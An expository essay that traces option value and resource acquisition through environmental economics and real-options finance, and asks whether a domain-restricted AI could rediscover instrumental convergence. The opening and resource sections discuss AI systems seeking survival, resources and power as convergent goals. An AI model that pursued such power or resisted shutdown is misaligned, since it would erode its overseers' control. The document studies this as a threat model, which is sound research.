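# Option value and instrumental resource acquisition: independent discoveries in four fields and what they imply for withholding knowledge from AI

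## What option value and instrumental resource acquisition are

Option value is the extra value a position has because it allows a choice to be made later instead of now. A landowner who leaves a valley wild can still dam it next year, but damming it is irreversible, so the untouched valley may be worth more than the income it yields in the meantime. Instrumental resource acquisition is gathering money, food, energy or other means before knowing what they will be used for. Both ideas concern the value of having more options.

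People in at least four fields have worked out some version of option value and instrumental resource acquisition. Environmental economists did so while asking when to develop wild land, finance theorists while asking when a firm should commit money to a factory, and evolutionary biologists while explaining why animals store food. Writers on AI similarly concluded that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to keep its options open and gather resources.

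One way to make an AI system safer might be to make it domain-restricted, which means limiting it to a single subject, such as mathematics, and giving it no information about people or itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called "STEM AI". But if economists and biologists independently discovered that open options and spare resources are worth having, a strong enough reasoner might discover it too, despite these restrictions. AI is already strong at mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

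How far the inference goes depends first on what there is to derive. The mathematical core is two inequalities, each with a proof of a few lines. Some terms need to be defined first.

### Expected value, irreversible choices and instrumental goals

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. To compare sums that arrive at different dates, analysts discount them, counting a later benefit for less than the same benefit today. *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for appraising public spending, sets the standard rate at 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, after removing inflation. At that rate, a benefit of £1,000 five years away counts as £842 today. Net present value (NPV) is expected benefits minus expected costs, all discounted to today. Business schools teach that a project should go ahead when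 its NPV is positive.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) argued that this rule is wrong when an investment is irreversible and the firm could have delayed it. An irreversible choice is one that can't be undone, or can be undone only at a cost. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel. The owner could sell it to another steel company, but if the owner is selling because demand for steel has fallen, the buyer will pay less for the same reason. Buying office equipment or trucks is partly irreversible, because even unused ones resell for well below their purchase price.

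*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) describes irreversibility using two periods. A decision-maker who preserves an ecosystem in the first period can either preserve or develop it in the second. If she develops it in the first, she has only one option in the second. On this description, an irreversible act is one that reduces the options available later.

The remaining terms come from philosophy. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it values for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it seeks because they help it achieve something further. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. The usual statement of it, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, combines two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental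 convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that something like money would improve the chances of achieving many goals, and the second is that those who have the goals will go after the money. Thorstad points out that money would help with plenty of his own aims, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about the law. The inequalities below support the first claim, but they are not enough on their own to predict what anyone will do.

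### The two inequalities

Let S be the set of outcomes that someone can reach, and let T be a bigger set that contains everything in S and perhaps more. Let u(s) be a number for how good outcome s is, by whatever standard the person uses. The larger-set inequality is then:

max of u over T ≥ max of u over S

To prove it, take the best outcome in S. It also belongs to T. The best outcome in T is at least as good as every outcome in T, and therefore at least as good as that one. (For infinite sets a best outcome may not exist, but the same argument works with upper bounds.)

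The proof works for any u, so we can assert the inequality for a person or a machine without knowing their goal. But the additions in T don't guarantee a gain, because the two maxima are equal if T adds only things that are useless for that goal.

Tarsney works out what this implies for an agent whose goals are unknown. He draws the agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, and gives it a choice between two situations, one of which makes available every outcome the other does and at least one more. The agent is more than 50% likely to pick the larger set of outcomes, because for some goals the larger set is better, and for the rest the two sets tie and the agent picks at random. To make the choice practically certain, Tarsney needs the stronger assumption that the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever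 it wants.

The other inequality is about learning. Let X and Y be the uncertain payoffs of two courses of action, and write E for expected value. The learn-first inequality is:

E[max(X, Y)] ≥ max(E[X], E[Y])

The left side is the average result when the chooser sees how things have turned out before taking the better course, and the right side is the average result when she must choose beforehand and takes the course with the better average. In every possible case max(X, Y) is at least as large as both X and Y, so its average is at least as large as both E[X] and E[Y], and therefore at least as large as the greater of them, which proves the inequality. The two sides are equal only when one course is at least as good as the other in every case with nonzero probability, because then seeing the outcome first would never improve her choice.

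The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general version in 1967, for any finite set of options and for evidence that settles only part of the question. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain it with taxes. Suppose a government may either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or give each state the regime that raises incomes there the most. No state has lower income under its own best regime than under the uniform one, so the national total cannot be lower. Each state stands for something one might learn, and each regime for an act one might choose. Good's theorem was also found more than once. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

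The learn-first inequality is the larger-set inequality applied to plans. Someone who must choose now between two acts has two plans, "always do X" and "always do Y". If she will first learn which of two things is true, she has four, because she can pair either act with either finding. The four include the original two, since she can ignore what she learns. Tarsney makes the same observation about Good's theorem. This matters for what a designer could hope to withhold, because both results rest on a single property of maxima that anyone who does optimisation uses constantly.

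The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that some ways of defining power make it useful by definition: "Cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable". Tarsney, who quotes the remark, grants that his own results are elementary but replies that they have a substantive implication. An agent that strictly prefers a larger set of options will give something up, or accept some risk of a bad outcome, to get it. The more obvious the theorem is, the less there is to hide from a system whose knowledge is restricted. But the proofs don't give a system any reason to think of itself as a chooser with a future to which they apply.

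### A project that can wait

Suppose a firm can buy a project for 100. The project is equally likely to be worth 150 or 70, and the firm will learn which after a year. Waiting costs nothing because there is no discounting and the price stays the same. The firm can choose whether to invest for each of the two values, so it has four possible plans.

| Plan | Result if worth 150 | Result if worth 70 | Average |
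|---|---|---|---|
| Invest whatever happens | +50 | −30 | 10 |
| Never invest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then invest only if it is worth 150 | +50 | 0 | 25 |
| Wait, then invest only if it is worth 70 | 0 | −30 | −15 |

Investing now has a positive NPV of 10, so under the textbook rule the firm should invest. But waiting is worth 25. The difference of 15 is the option value, and all of it comes from avoiding a loss of 30 in the bad case, which happens half of the time. The fourth plan is foolish, but having it available does no harm as long as nobody has to choose it.

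The firm gains from waiting here only because it learns something. If it learned nothing during the year, its best plan would still average 10. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, states more generally that there is no gain from delay when further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

Partial information falls in between. Suppose the firm can get only a market survey, which is right 80% of the time in either case. The project is worth 34 on average after a favourable survey (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30) and −14 after an unfavourable one, so the firm invests only if the survey is favourable, and this plan averages 17. If the survey is right 62.5% of the time or less, the firm does no better by staying out after an unfavourable result than by investing anyway, so the survey is worth nothing even if it still carries some information.

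Pindyck's example has the same structure but adds the revenue lost by waiting. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, the NPV of building today is $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the firm should build now, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a low price. A firm that had to build now or never should build even at $800.

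### How resources enlarge the set

In the project example, the firm protects a set of outcomes it can already reach. More resources make such a set larger. A person with a budget of 100 can buy anything she could buy with 50, so the larger-set inequality applies whatever she wants to buy.

Extra fuel can be valuable even before a driver knows where she needs to go. Suppose she will learn tomorrow which of three places she has to reach. They are 40, 70 and 90 kilometres away along different roads, each is equally likely, and arriving is worth 300 to her. With fuel for 50 kilometres, she can make the trip in one case out of three, which is worth 100 on average. With fuel for 100 kilometres, she can make it in every case, which is worth 300, so the extra fuel is worth 200 to her today. But if she fills the tank, sets off tonight on a guess, and drives 30 kilometres down the wrong road and back,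 she has fuel left for 40 kilometres and can reach only the nearest place. The extra fuel put all three places in range, and waiting for the news would have kept them there.

Survival fits the same pattern, in Tarsney's account. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent could also do nothing if that were best, so the survivor's options include the destroyed agent's. Writers on AI often use the word "power" to cover survival, information and resources. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalises power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

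Tarsney is more cautious about resources than about survival. He thinks it takes a good deal of idealisation to say that money, energy or computing power helps with any end. He adds that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither set of possibilities contains the other and the larger-set inequality does not apply. The driver's example avoids this difficulty because her fuel is free and she has no other use for her time.

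### The conditions that the proofs assume

Both inequalities are theorems, so where they mislead, the fault lies in applying them to a situation that does not meet their assumptions. Three of these matter most in practice:

1. Holding the options is free. Ahmed and Salow take "free" to exclude costs in money, in time and in lost opportunities. In the 150/70 example, a fee of more than 15 for the right to wait makes investing now the better plan.
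2. Nobody reacts to one's holding them. The proof of the larger-set inequality gives each outcome the same value in both sets, and this fails if other people behave differently towards someone who has more options or who waits. If a rival would take the project during the year with a probability above 60%, the firm should not wait.
3. The chooser picks well later. The word "max" in both formulas stands for a person or a system that will in fact find the best item and take it. A firm that would misread the outcome more than three times in eight, and act on its mistake, does better to invest today.

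## Option value in environmental economics

Economists first argued about option value using the example of a park that loses money. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod imagined a private owner of a unique place, such as Sequoia National Park, who charges each visitor the most they would pay. If this income does not cover the park's costs, then by standard reasoning the owner should close it. Weisbrod objected that some people who are not visiting now would pay to keep the chance of visiting later, including some who will never go. The owner cannot charge them, so he may close a park that is worth more than it costs to run.

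Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reviewed the long exchange of replies that followed. Weisbrod held that people have this "option demand" for every good, but that it matters only when they buy the good rarely and unpredictably and restarting production would be very expensive. Millard Long replied in 1967 that option value was just consumer surplus, the existing term for the benefit people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. He called option value the "unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", and thought that adding the two together counted one benefit twice. Cotton Lindsay disagreed, comparing the payment for the option to an insurance premium.

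### Option value as a risk premium

Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman made the insurance idea precise in 1971. They defined option value as the most a person would pay today for a guaranteed right to visit later at a set price, minus the consumer surplus she can expect on average from that right. They argued that option value is positive for anyone who is risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average.

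Their proof assumed that, at any given income, a person who wants to visit the park and can do so is exactly as well off as she would be if she did not want to visit. Claude Henry pointed out in 1974 that the result depended on this assumption, and Reiling and Anderson saw no reason to accept it.

Richard Schmalensee had already shown in 1972 that option value can be positive or negative. Suppose a risk-averse woman is equally likely to earn 100 in a good year or 50 in a bad one, and a visit to the park is worth 20 to her, but only in a good year. Her expected surplus is 10. If she pays 10 for the option, she ends up with the equivalent of 110 in a good year and 40 in a bad one. Her average is still 75, but the gap between the years has grown, so she will pay less than 10 and her option value is negative. If the visit is worth 20 only in a bad year, perhaps because she then can't afford to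 go abroad, the same payment leaves her with 90 or 60. This narrows the gap, so she will pay more than 10 and her option value is positive.

Preserving land can also bring risks, such as the floods and power failures that a dam might have prevented (Fisher and Krutilla, *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, 1983). Schmalensee advised analysts to use expected surplus and accept that it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. The OECD takes much the same view today, since calculating the correction requires detailed knowledge of people's attitudes to risk, and the evidence suggests that leaving it out causes no major errors.

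### The value of expecting to learn

In 1974, ten years after Weisbrod's paper, two papers introduced a different idea that has lasted better. One was by Henry. The other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), began from Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probability as certain. Weisbrod's visitor doesn't know whether she will want the park, whereas the decision-maker in the 1974 papers doesn't know what the land is worth. She expects to find out, but one of her choices would make that information useless.

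Fisher and Krutilla illustrate such a choice with the geysers of Yellowstone. A government that protects them can repeal the law later and use the hot water to generate electricity. If it builds power stations first, the pressure underground will eventually fall and the geysers will stop permanently.

In the model, a planner faces the two-period choice already described, with the land either wild (0) or developed (1) in each period. B₁ is the benefits in the first period, which she knows, and B₂ is the benefits in the second, discounted to the present. B₂ depends on θ, something she does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land contains a useful drug. B₁ and B₂ include all benefits, even any natural value that survives development. The derivation follows Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

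1. If the planner develops now, she has no choice left to make in the second period. Her expected benefits are D = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)], whether or not she later learns θ.
2. If she preserves now but expects to learn nothing, she has to choose the second-period use by comparing averages. Her expected benefits are P = B₁(0) + max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]).
3. If she preserves now and will learn θ before choosing again, she can pick the better use in every case. Her expected benefits are L = B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))].
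4. Quasi-option value is L − P. The term B₁(0) cancels, which leaves E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] − max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]).

The last expression cannot be negative, because it is the difference between the two sides of the learn-first inequality, where the two courses of action are the two uses of the land. Fisher proves this using Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of convex functions, which applies because the maximum is a convex function.

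For example, suppose a valley will be worth 100 in the second period if it is developed. If it is still wild, there is a one-in-four chance that a valuable plant turns up and the valley is worth 200. Otherwise it is worth 40, so the average is 80. Developing now brings 10 in the first period and leaving the valley wild brings nothing, so D is 110. P is 100, because a planner who waits but learns nothing will develop in the second period anyway. L is 125, because a planner who learns the valley's value before deciding keeps it wild in the one case in four where it is worth 200 and develops it otherwise. Quasi-option value, the difference between L and P, is 25, and she should wait because L is greater than D.

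This result doesn't depend on risk aversion. The planner cares only about expected benefits, and the 25 is the expected value of a one-in-four chance to do better by 100. Arrow and Fisher's idea therefore avoids the problem Cicchetti and Freeman ran into, because its sign doesn't depend on anyone's psychology or on how income varies from year to year. Arrow and Fisher called it *quasi*-option value to distinguish it from the option value that Cicchetti and Freeman studied, though many later writers dropped the prefix.

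### Henry's irreversibility effect

Suppose an analyst replaces the unknown value of the wild valley with its average, 80, and treats the future as certain. He will recommend development whenever it brings any extra gain in the first period. The planner who expects to learn should develop at once only if that gain exceeds 25. So when the gain is between 0 and 25, the analyst recommends developing land that should be left alone, and he never makes the opposite mistake. Henry called this bias towards irreversible development the irreversibility effect.

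Fisher remarks that using averages this way may look irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had done it. They already knew the mathematics but had missed that the order of choosing and learning mattered.

Fisher and Krutilla show that a planner who ignores learning will make the right choice if she receives a subsidy equal to quasi-option value for preserving the valley. A tax of 25 on development would have the same effect. Either correction only raises the standard a project has to meet. If developing the valley now brought an extra 40, the planner should go ahead despite the tax. Arrow and Fisher said explicitly that irreversible actions are sometimes worth taking.

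In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) tried to estimate quasi-option value for a real place. In the 1970s a deliberate search in the Sierra de Manantlán, in Mexico, found a wild perennial relative of maize. Farmers replant maize every year, so a perennial crop could save them a great deal. Fisher and Hanemann considered whether to develop or preserve the area as the decision would have looked in 1976, before the discovery. They gave preservation a 25% chance of yielding any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and development a 90% chance, with a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, yet quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion. Development would have had to beat preservation by that much in the first period to be worth starting. The supply and demand curves for maize came from published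 estimates, but the probabilities were invented, so the calculation shows only that quasi-option value can be large under plausible assumptions.

### What Hanemann clarified

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. The value of information compares the best plan for someone who will learn with the best plan for someone who won't, and the two plans may start with different choices. Quasi-option value compares two such people when both preserve in the first period, so it is the value of learning *conditional on preserving*.

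The valley shows the difference if we vary the extra gain from developing it in the first period.

| Extra first-period gain from developing | Best first choice without learning | Best first choice with learning | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Preserve | Preserve | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | Develop | Preserve | 25 | 15 |
| 40 | Develop | Develop | 25 | 0 |

In the last row, the planner should develop immediately, and any news will come too late for her to use, so information is worth nothing to her. Quasi-option value is still 25 because it measures what learning would add if she preserved. In the middle row, her best plan without information is worth 110 rather than 100, so information gains her less. Hanemann describes quasi-option value as bounded by the value of information, and Fisher and Hanemann's proof shows that this is a lower bound, so quasi-option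 value is equal to or greater than the value of information.

Confusion on this point led Freeman to argue in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) that he had instead calculated the net benefit of preserving over developing, which can be negative. In the last row of the table, this net benefit is −15, because preserving is worth 125 and developing is worth 140.

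The original model assumes that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. Hanemann also found that when a planner can develop any fraction of the land and benefits are not proportional, the prospect of learning no longer guarantees that she should develop less. Fisher and Krutilla found a special case in which the guarantee still holds. If the planner can divide the land into parcels, and the benefits of developing one do not depend on what happens to the others, she can apply the all-or-nothing argument to each parcel. They admitted that this independence is doubtful, and in an ecosystem it would often fail.

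When a tract can be partly developed, the tax needed to correct a planner who ignores learning can also differ from the value of learning. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, pointed out that the tax applies to the next hectare she might develop, whereas the value of learning is a total for the whole tract. The two are equal in the simple model because the only possible development there covers the whole tract. Graham-Tomasi proposed calling the marginal quantity a "quasi-option tax". He also proved that the prospect of full information does reduce development in one common case, where benefits depend only on the amounts of wild and developed land and each further hectare of either adds less than the one before.

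### When expecting to learn favours the irreversible choice

The effect can reverse. Suppose a reservoir manager has 10 units of water, and whatever she uses today is gone. Next year one of two villages will need 3 units and the other will need 1, but she doesn't know which is which, and a shortage in either would be a disaster. If she must send the water before finding out, she has to keep 6 units, 3 for each village. If she will find out first, 4 are enough. The prospect of learning therefore raises her irreversible use of water today from 4 units to 6.

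This can't happen when the choice is all or nothing, because information is useless to someone who has nothing left to allocate. Flexibility and information are often complements, but in the reservoir they are substitutes, since information is worth more to a manager who kept 4 units than to one who kept 6 and could do without it.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general condition for telling the cases apart. It depends on how much one more unit of the preserved stock would be worth to the decision-maker next period, given each belief she might hold by then. Better information spreads those possible beliefs further apart, since she will end up more confident one way or the other. If the unit's worth is a convex function of her beliefs, spreading them out raises its average worth, and she should preserve more today. If the function is concave,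 she should preserve less, as in the reservoir, where the fifth and sixth units are valuable to a manager who doesn't know which village needs more but worthless to one who does.

Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a chapter also titled *Quasi-Option Value*, applied Epstein's theorem to forests, fossil fuels and other resources over many periods. He found that without restrictions on the benefits, the irreversibility effect can fail and the corrective tax can be negative. Under the conditions he used, the prospect of better information increases preservation only if some possible findings would lead the planner to develop more next year and others would lead her to stop. Otherwise, the prospect of that information gives her no reason to change what she does today.

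Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concluded that the irreversibility effect holds, and Epstein's condition applies, more widely than economists had generally recognised. But they found that the effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which means they are very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. Substitution is similarly limited between the villages in the reservoir example, since extra water in one does not make up for a shortage in the other.

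Arrow and Fisher's model is also limited by its assumption that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California, and drilling is already a form of development. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, showed in 1984 that the usual conclusion does not apply in such cases, because the argument for developing a little is stronger when that is the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this in their reply, but thought such cases unusual in conservation. The main uncertainty there is about what wild land is worth, and biologists reduce it by studying the plants, which they can do only while the plants exist. How much development is needed to learn is also an empirical question, and a few exploratory wells involve much less development than an oilfield.

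### Climate policy and two kinds of irreversibility

Climate policy is the hardest case for the simple rule because both main choices are irreversible. Warming may do permanent damage, but money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. The OECD notes that people have used the risk of wasted spending to argue for delay.

Suppose that cutting emissions costs 40, which nobody can recover, and prevents all the damage from warming. Without cuts, warming will cost either 100 or 10, with equal probability. If the government waits to learn which, it can cut only in the severe case, and its average cost is 25 instead of the 40 it would spend by cutting now. But if the delay itself causes permanent damage of 30 in the severe case, the average cost of waiting rises to 40 and the advantage disappears. With any greater damage, the government should cut now. Both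 the spending and the damage are irreversible, so the government has to compare how much it would lose by being unable to undo each one before it can tell whether irreversibility favours cutting now or waiting.

Waiting for evidence is also less useful when the evidence lags behind the damage. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator gases that destroy ozone. They mostly escape after people scrap their refrigerators, and the skin cancers they cause appear later still. By the time observers can measure the harm, it is too late to prevent much of the rest.

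### Quasi-option value in official guidance

The OECD's handbook for governments presents quasi-option value as a reason to consider postponing an irreversible decision, and warns analysts not to list it among the benefits of an environment. Unlike recreation or clean water, which people receive from the environment, quasi-option value is a gain from making a better decision. Analysts can calculate it only by comparing a plan that uses later information with one that ignores it. An analyst who has already worked out the best plan, including what to do after each possible discovery, does not need to know the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman on this in 1985, although they disagreed with him about its sign.

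The OECD handbook's definition differs slightly from Arrow and Fisher's. It measures the gain from waiting against the better of two commitments, developing now or preserving forever. In the valley with an extra first-period gain of 10, developing now is worth 110 and preserving forever is worth 80, so the handbook's figure would be 15 instead of 25.

An analyst who mixes the definitions can make the wrong decision. In the usual now-or-never comparison, the net present value of developing the valley is 110 − 80 = 30. Since 30 is more than the quasi-option value of 25, she might wrongly conclude that development should begin. Traeger shows that she must add to the quasi-option value what he calls the simple option value, the benefit of being able to develop later even if nobody learns anything. Here that is 100 − 80 = 20. The two option values total 45, which exceeds 30, so she should wait.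 Comparing 125 with 110 directly gives the same result.

Researchers have made few estimates for real decisions. The handbook cites a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest. But it mattered considerably less than questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value would rise as forests became scarcer. A survey about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, found a large effect. The answers implied that people would pay over 75% less on average for an improvement now if that meant giving up a year in which to learn more about it, though only 158 people took part.

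## Real options in finance

Finance theorists came to the value of waiting through call options, which traders already bought and sold. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price (the exercise price) within a set period. A firm that could build a factory next year is in a similar position, because it can pay a known cost for something of uncertain value, or decline to. Once economists could calculate what a call option was worth, they could also estimate the value of the firm's freedom to wait.

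### Pricing an option by copying it

*The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) gives a formula for pricing an option on a share without knowing the share's expected return or investors' attitudes to risk. Black and Scholes reviewed several earlier formulas and found them all incomplete, because each contained at least one arbitrary quantity.

It avoids both by replication, copying the option's payoffs with other assets. *Black, Merton, and Scholes* (Duffie, 1997) gives a simple example. A share costs 100 today and will cost either 102 or 98 tomorrow. An option to buy the share tomorrow for 100 will therefore be worth either 2 or nothing. Ignoring interest, someone who buys half a share and borrows 49 will also have 2 after repaying the loan if the share rises (51 − 49) and nothing if it falls (49 − 49). This copy costs 50 − 49 = 1, so the option must cost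 1 too. If it cost more, a trader could sell the option, buy the copy and keep the difference without risk. The calculation uses the share's price but not the chance of a rise, although that chance affects the price.

Over a longer period the share can take many values, and a fixed half-share no longer copies the option. Black and Scholes solved this by adjusting the holding continuously. In their example a share costs $15, and an option on it costs $5 and gains about 50 cents when the share gains a dollar. A trader who owns one share and has sold two options is protected against small rises and falls in the price. If she keeps adjusting the ratio as the price moves, her position carries no risk, so it must earn the ordinary interest rate. This requirement leads to a differential equation that physicists already used for the flow of heat, and its solution is the Black-Scholes formula.

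According to Duffie, Fischer Black had the equation by 1969 but could not at first solve it, and Robert Merton supplied the replication argument. William Sharpe later devised the example with two prices, which needs only school algebra instead of the calculus for random processes that the earlier version requires.

Black and Scholes also noticed that the shares of an indebted company are a kind of option, because the shareholders can either repay the lenders and keep the company's assets or walk away and lose only their shares. Merton apparently had the same idea independently, having missed the talk where Black and Scholes presented it.

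### Opportunities as options

Stewart Myers extended the idea to a firm's own plans while studying why companies do not borrow as much as they can. *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers 1976; published in a journal in 1977) divides a company's value into the assets it already has and its opportunities to invest later. Each opportunity is a call option whose exercise price is the cost of the investment. Myers named these opportunities "real options". He thought the division was a matter of degree, since even an existing plant needs maintenance and advertising that its owner may choose not to pay for.

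The value of a real option also depends on who will decide whether to use it. Suppose a company owes 50 and its only asset is the chance to spend 100 on something worth 130. The shareholders would have to put in the 100, and after repaying the lenders they would keep only 80. They will refuse, even though the project is worth 30 more than it costs. Myers concluded that risky debt lowers the value of a company with good opportunities, because investors expect it to pass some of them up. The learn-first inequality assumes that the chooser will pick the best course later, and here the shareholders have a reason not to.

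Pindyck used replication to value the right to build his widget factory. Next year the right will be worth $850 if the price of a widget rises to $150, and nothing if it falls to $50. Suppose the firm also borrows 8.5 widgets and sells them, agreeing to buy them back next year and to pay the lender a fee of $85. If the price rises, the firm gains $850 from the right and spends $1,275 buying back the widgets. If the price falls, it gains nothing and spends $425. Either way it is down $425 plus the fee. Since the combination has no risk, it must earn the interest rate, so the right must be worth $386 today, the same figure Pindyck had found by averaging over the two cases. He also showed that hedging does not remove the value of waiting. If the firm built now and sold off all its price risk in a futures market, its NPV would still be $300, which is less than $386.

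### Bernanke on bad news

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980, published in a journal in 1983), Ben Bernanke sought to explain why investment swings so sharply over the business cycle. He derived the rule that a firm should stop waiting and invest if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

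For the earlier project that costs 100 and will be worth 150 or 70, this gives the same limit of 15 on what the firm should pay to wait. Raising the good outcome from 150 to 250 doesn't change the limit, because it adds 50 to the average result of both investing now and waiting. Lowering the bad outcome from 70 to 50 raises the limit to 25. Only the possible bad news affects the timing, even for a firm that doesn't mind risk.

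Bernanke applied this to a country that imports energy after its suppliers form a cartel. Suppose a machine that uses a lot of energy earns 10 a year without the cartel and 5 with it, while an energy-saving machine always earns 7. The cartel exists this year, and next year it will either have collapsed or become permanent, with equal probability. If investors value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the first machine is worth 72.5 on average and the second 70. Waiting a year and then choosing the right machine is worth 76.5, although idle money earns nothing in the meantime. (Bernanke's own model has the cartel's prospects improve gradually for as long as it survives.)

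If many investors face the same uncertainty, they all stop investing, and when it clears they all invest at once. Bernanke thought a single event could produce a cycle this way.

### A mine that can close and reopen

In *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, Brennan and Schwartz (1985) considered a copper mine whose owner can close it temporarily, reopen it or abandon it for good. Copper suits the replication argument because traders can buy and sell it for future delivery, so a portfolio of copper contracts can copy the mine's risk.

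The owner has to consider how each decision affects the next one. Suppose closing the mine costs 3 and reopening it costs 3. If the mine would lose 2 this year but the copper price may well recover next year, accepting the loss is cheaper than paying 6 to close and reopen. If the mine is already closed and would earn only 2 this year, the owner should not pay 3 to reopen it when the price may soon fall back. The price at which she closes is therefore lower than the price at which she reopens. Between the two prices, one mine may be running while an identical one stands idle, because the first was open and the second was closed when the price entered this range.

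Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Pindyck mentions foreign firms' sales in the United States, which grew when the dollar was strong and persisted long after it weakened.

### How far above cost to wait

The examples so far allow a decision on only one or two dates. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, final version 1986), McDonald and Siegel let the firm invest at any moment and ask how valuable a project should be before it does. They begin with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park, where a government can postpone construction but cannot undo it.

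Let V be what the completed project would be worth today, and let I be the fixed cost of building it. V follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that its percentage changes are random and independent of its past ones:

dV = (r − δ)V dt + σV dz

Here dV is the change in V during a very short time dt, and dz is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt. The volatility σ measures how widely V's yearly percentage changes vary. The interest rate is r. The payout rate δ is the completed project's yearly income as a fraction of V. An owner who doesn't mind risk expects a total return of r and receives δ of it as income, so V grows at r − δ on average. A firm that has not built yet goes without this income, so δ is the cost of waiting.

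The derivation has four steps.

1. Suppose the firm plans to build when V first reaches some level V\*. It will then gain V\* − I. If D is the value today of receiving £1 at that moment, the plan is worth (V\* − I)D.
2. Someone who is owed that £1 receives nothing in the meantime, so D must grow at the rate r on average. Itô's lemma, the rule for finding how a function of a random process changes, turns this into ½σ²V²D″ + (r − δ)VD′ = rD, where D′ and D″ are the first and second derivatives of D with respect to V. The term with σ² appears because D is a curved function of V, so the effects of rises and falls in V do not cancel out.
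3. Try D = (V/V\*)^β, which equals 1 when V reaches V\*, as it should. Substituting it gives ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0. The left side is −r at β = 0 and −δ at β = 1, so if both rates are positive, one solution is negative and the other is greater than 1. The negative solution would make D grow without limit as V approached zero, so β is the solution greater than 1.
4. The plan is therefore worth (V\* − I)(V/V\*)^β, and the firm should choose the V\* that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to V\* to zero gives V\* = β(V\* − I), and so

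V\* = [β/(β − 1)] × I

Since β is greater than 1, the threshold is always above the cost, so the firm should delay some projects with a positive NPV and keep the right to build them.

With a volatility of 20% and r and δ both at 4%, the equation becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β = 2 and V\* = 2I. The firm waits until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel give this as a rule of thumb for any project whose value has no expected growth and whose variance σ² equals the interest rate. They considered these numbers reasonable because 20% was also the volatility of the stock market.

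If the cost is 100, the right to build is worth V²/400 for any V up to 200. The last column below shows this value minus what the firm would have if it had to build now or never.

| V | Gain from building now | Value of the right to build | Extra value from being able to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 150 | 50 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) call this extra value "option value" in *Investment under Uncertainty*, the book that brought this work together. Quasi-option value is a different comparison because it assumes postponement. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) equates the Dixit-Pindyck value with what traders call an option's time value, the part of its worth that does not come from using it immediately.

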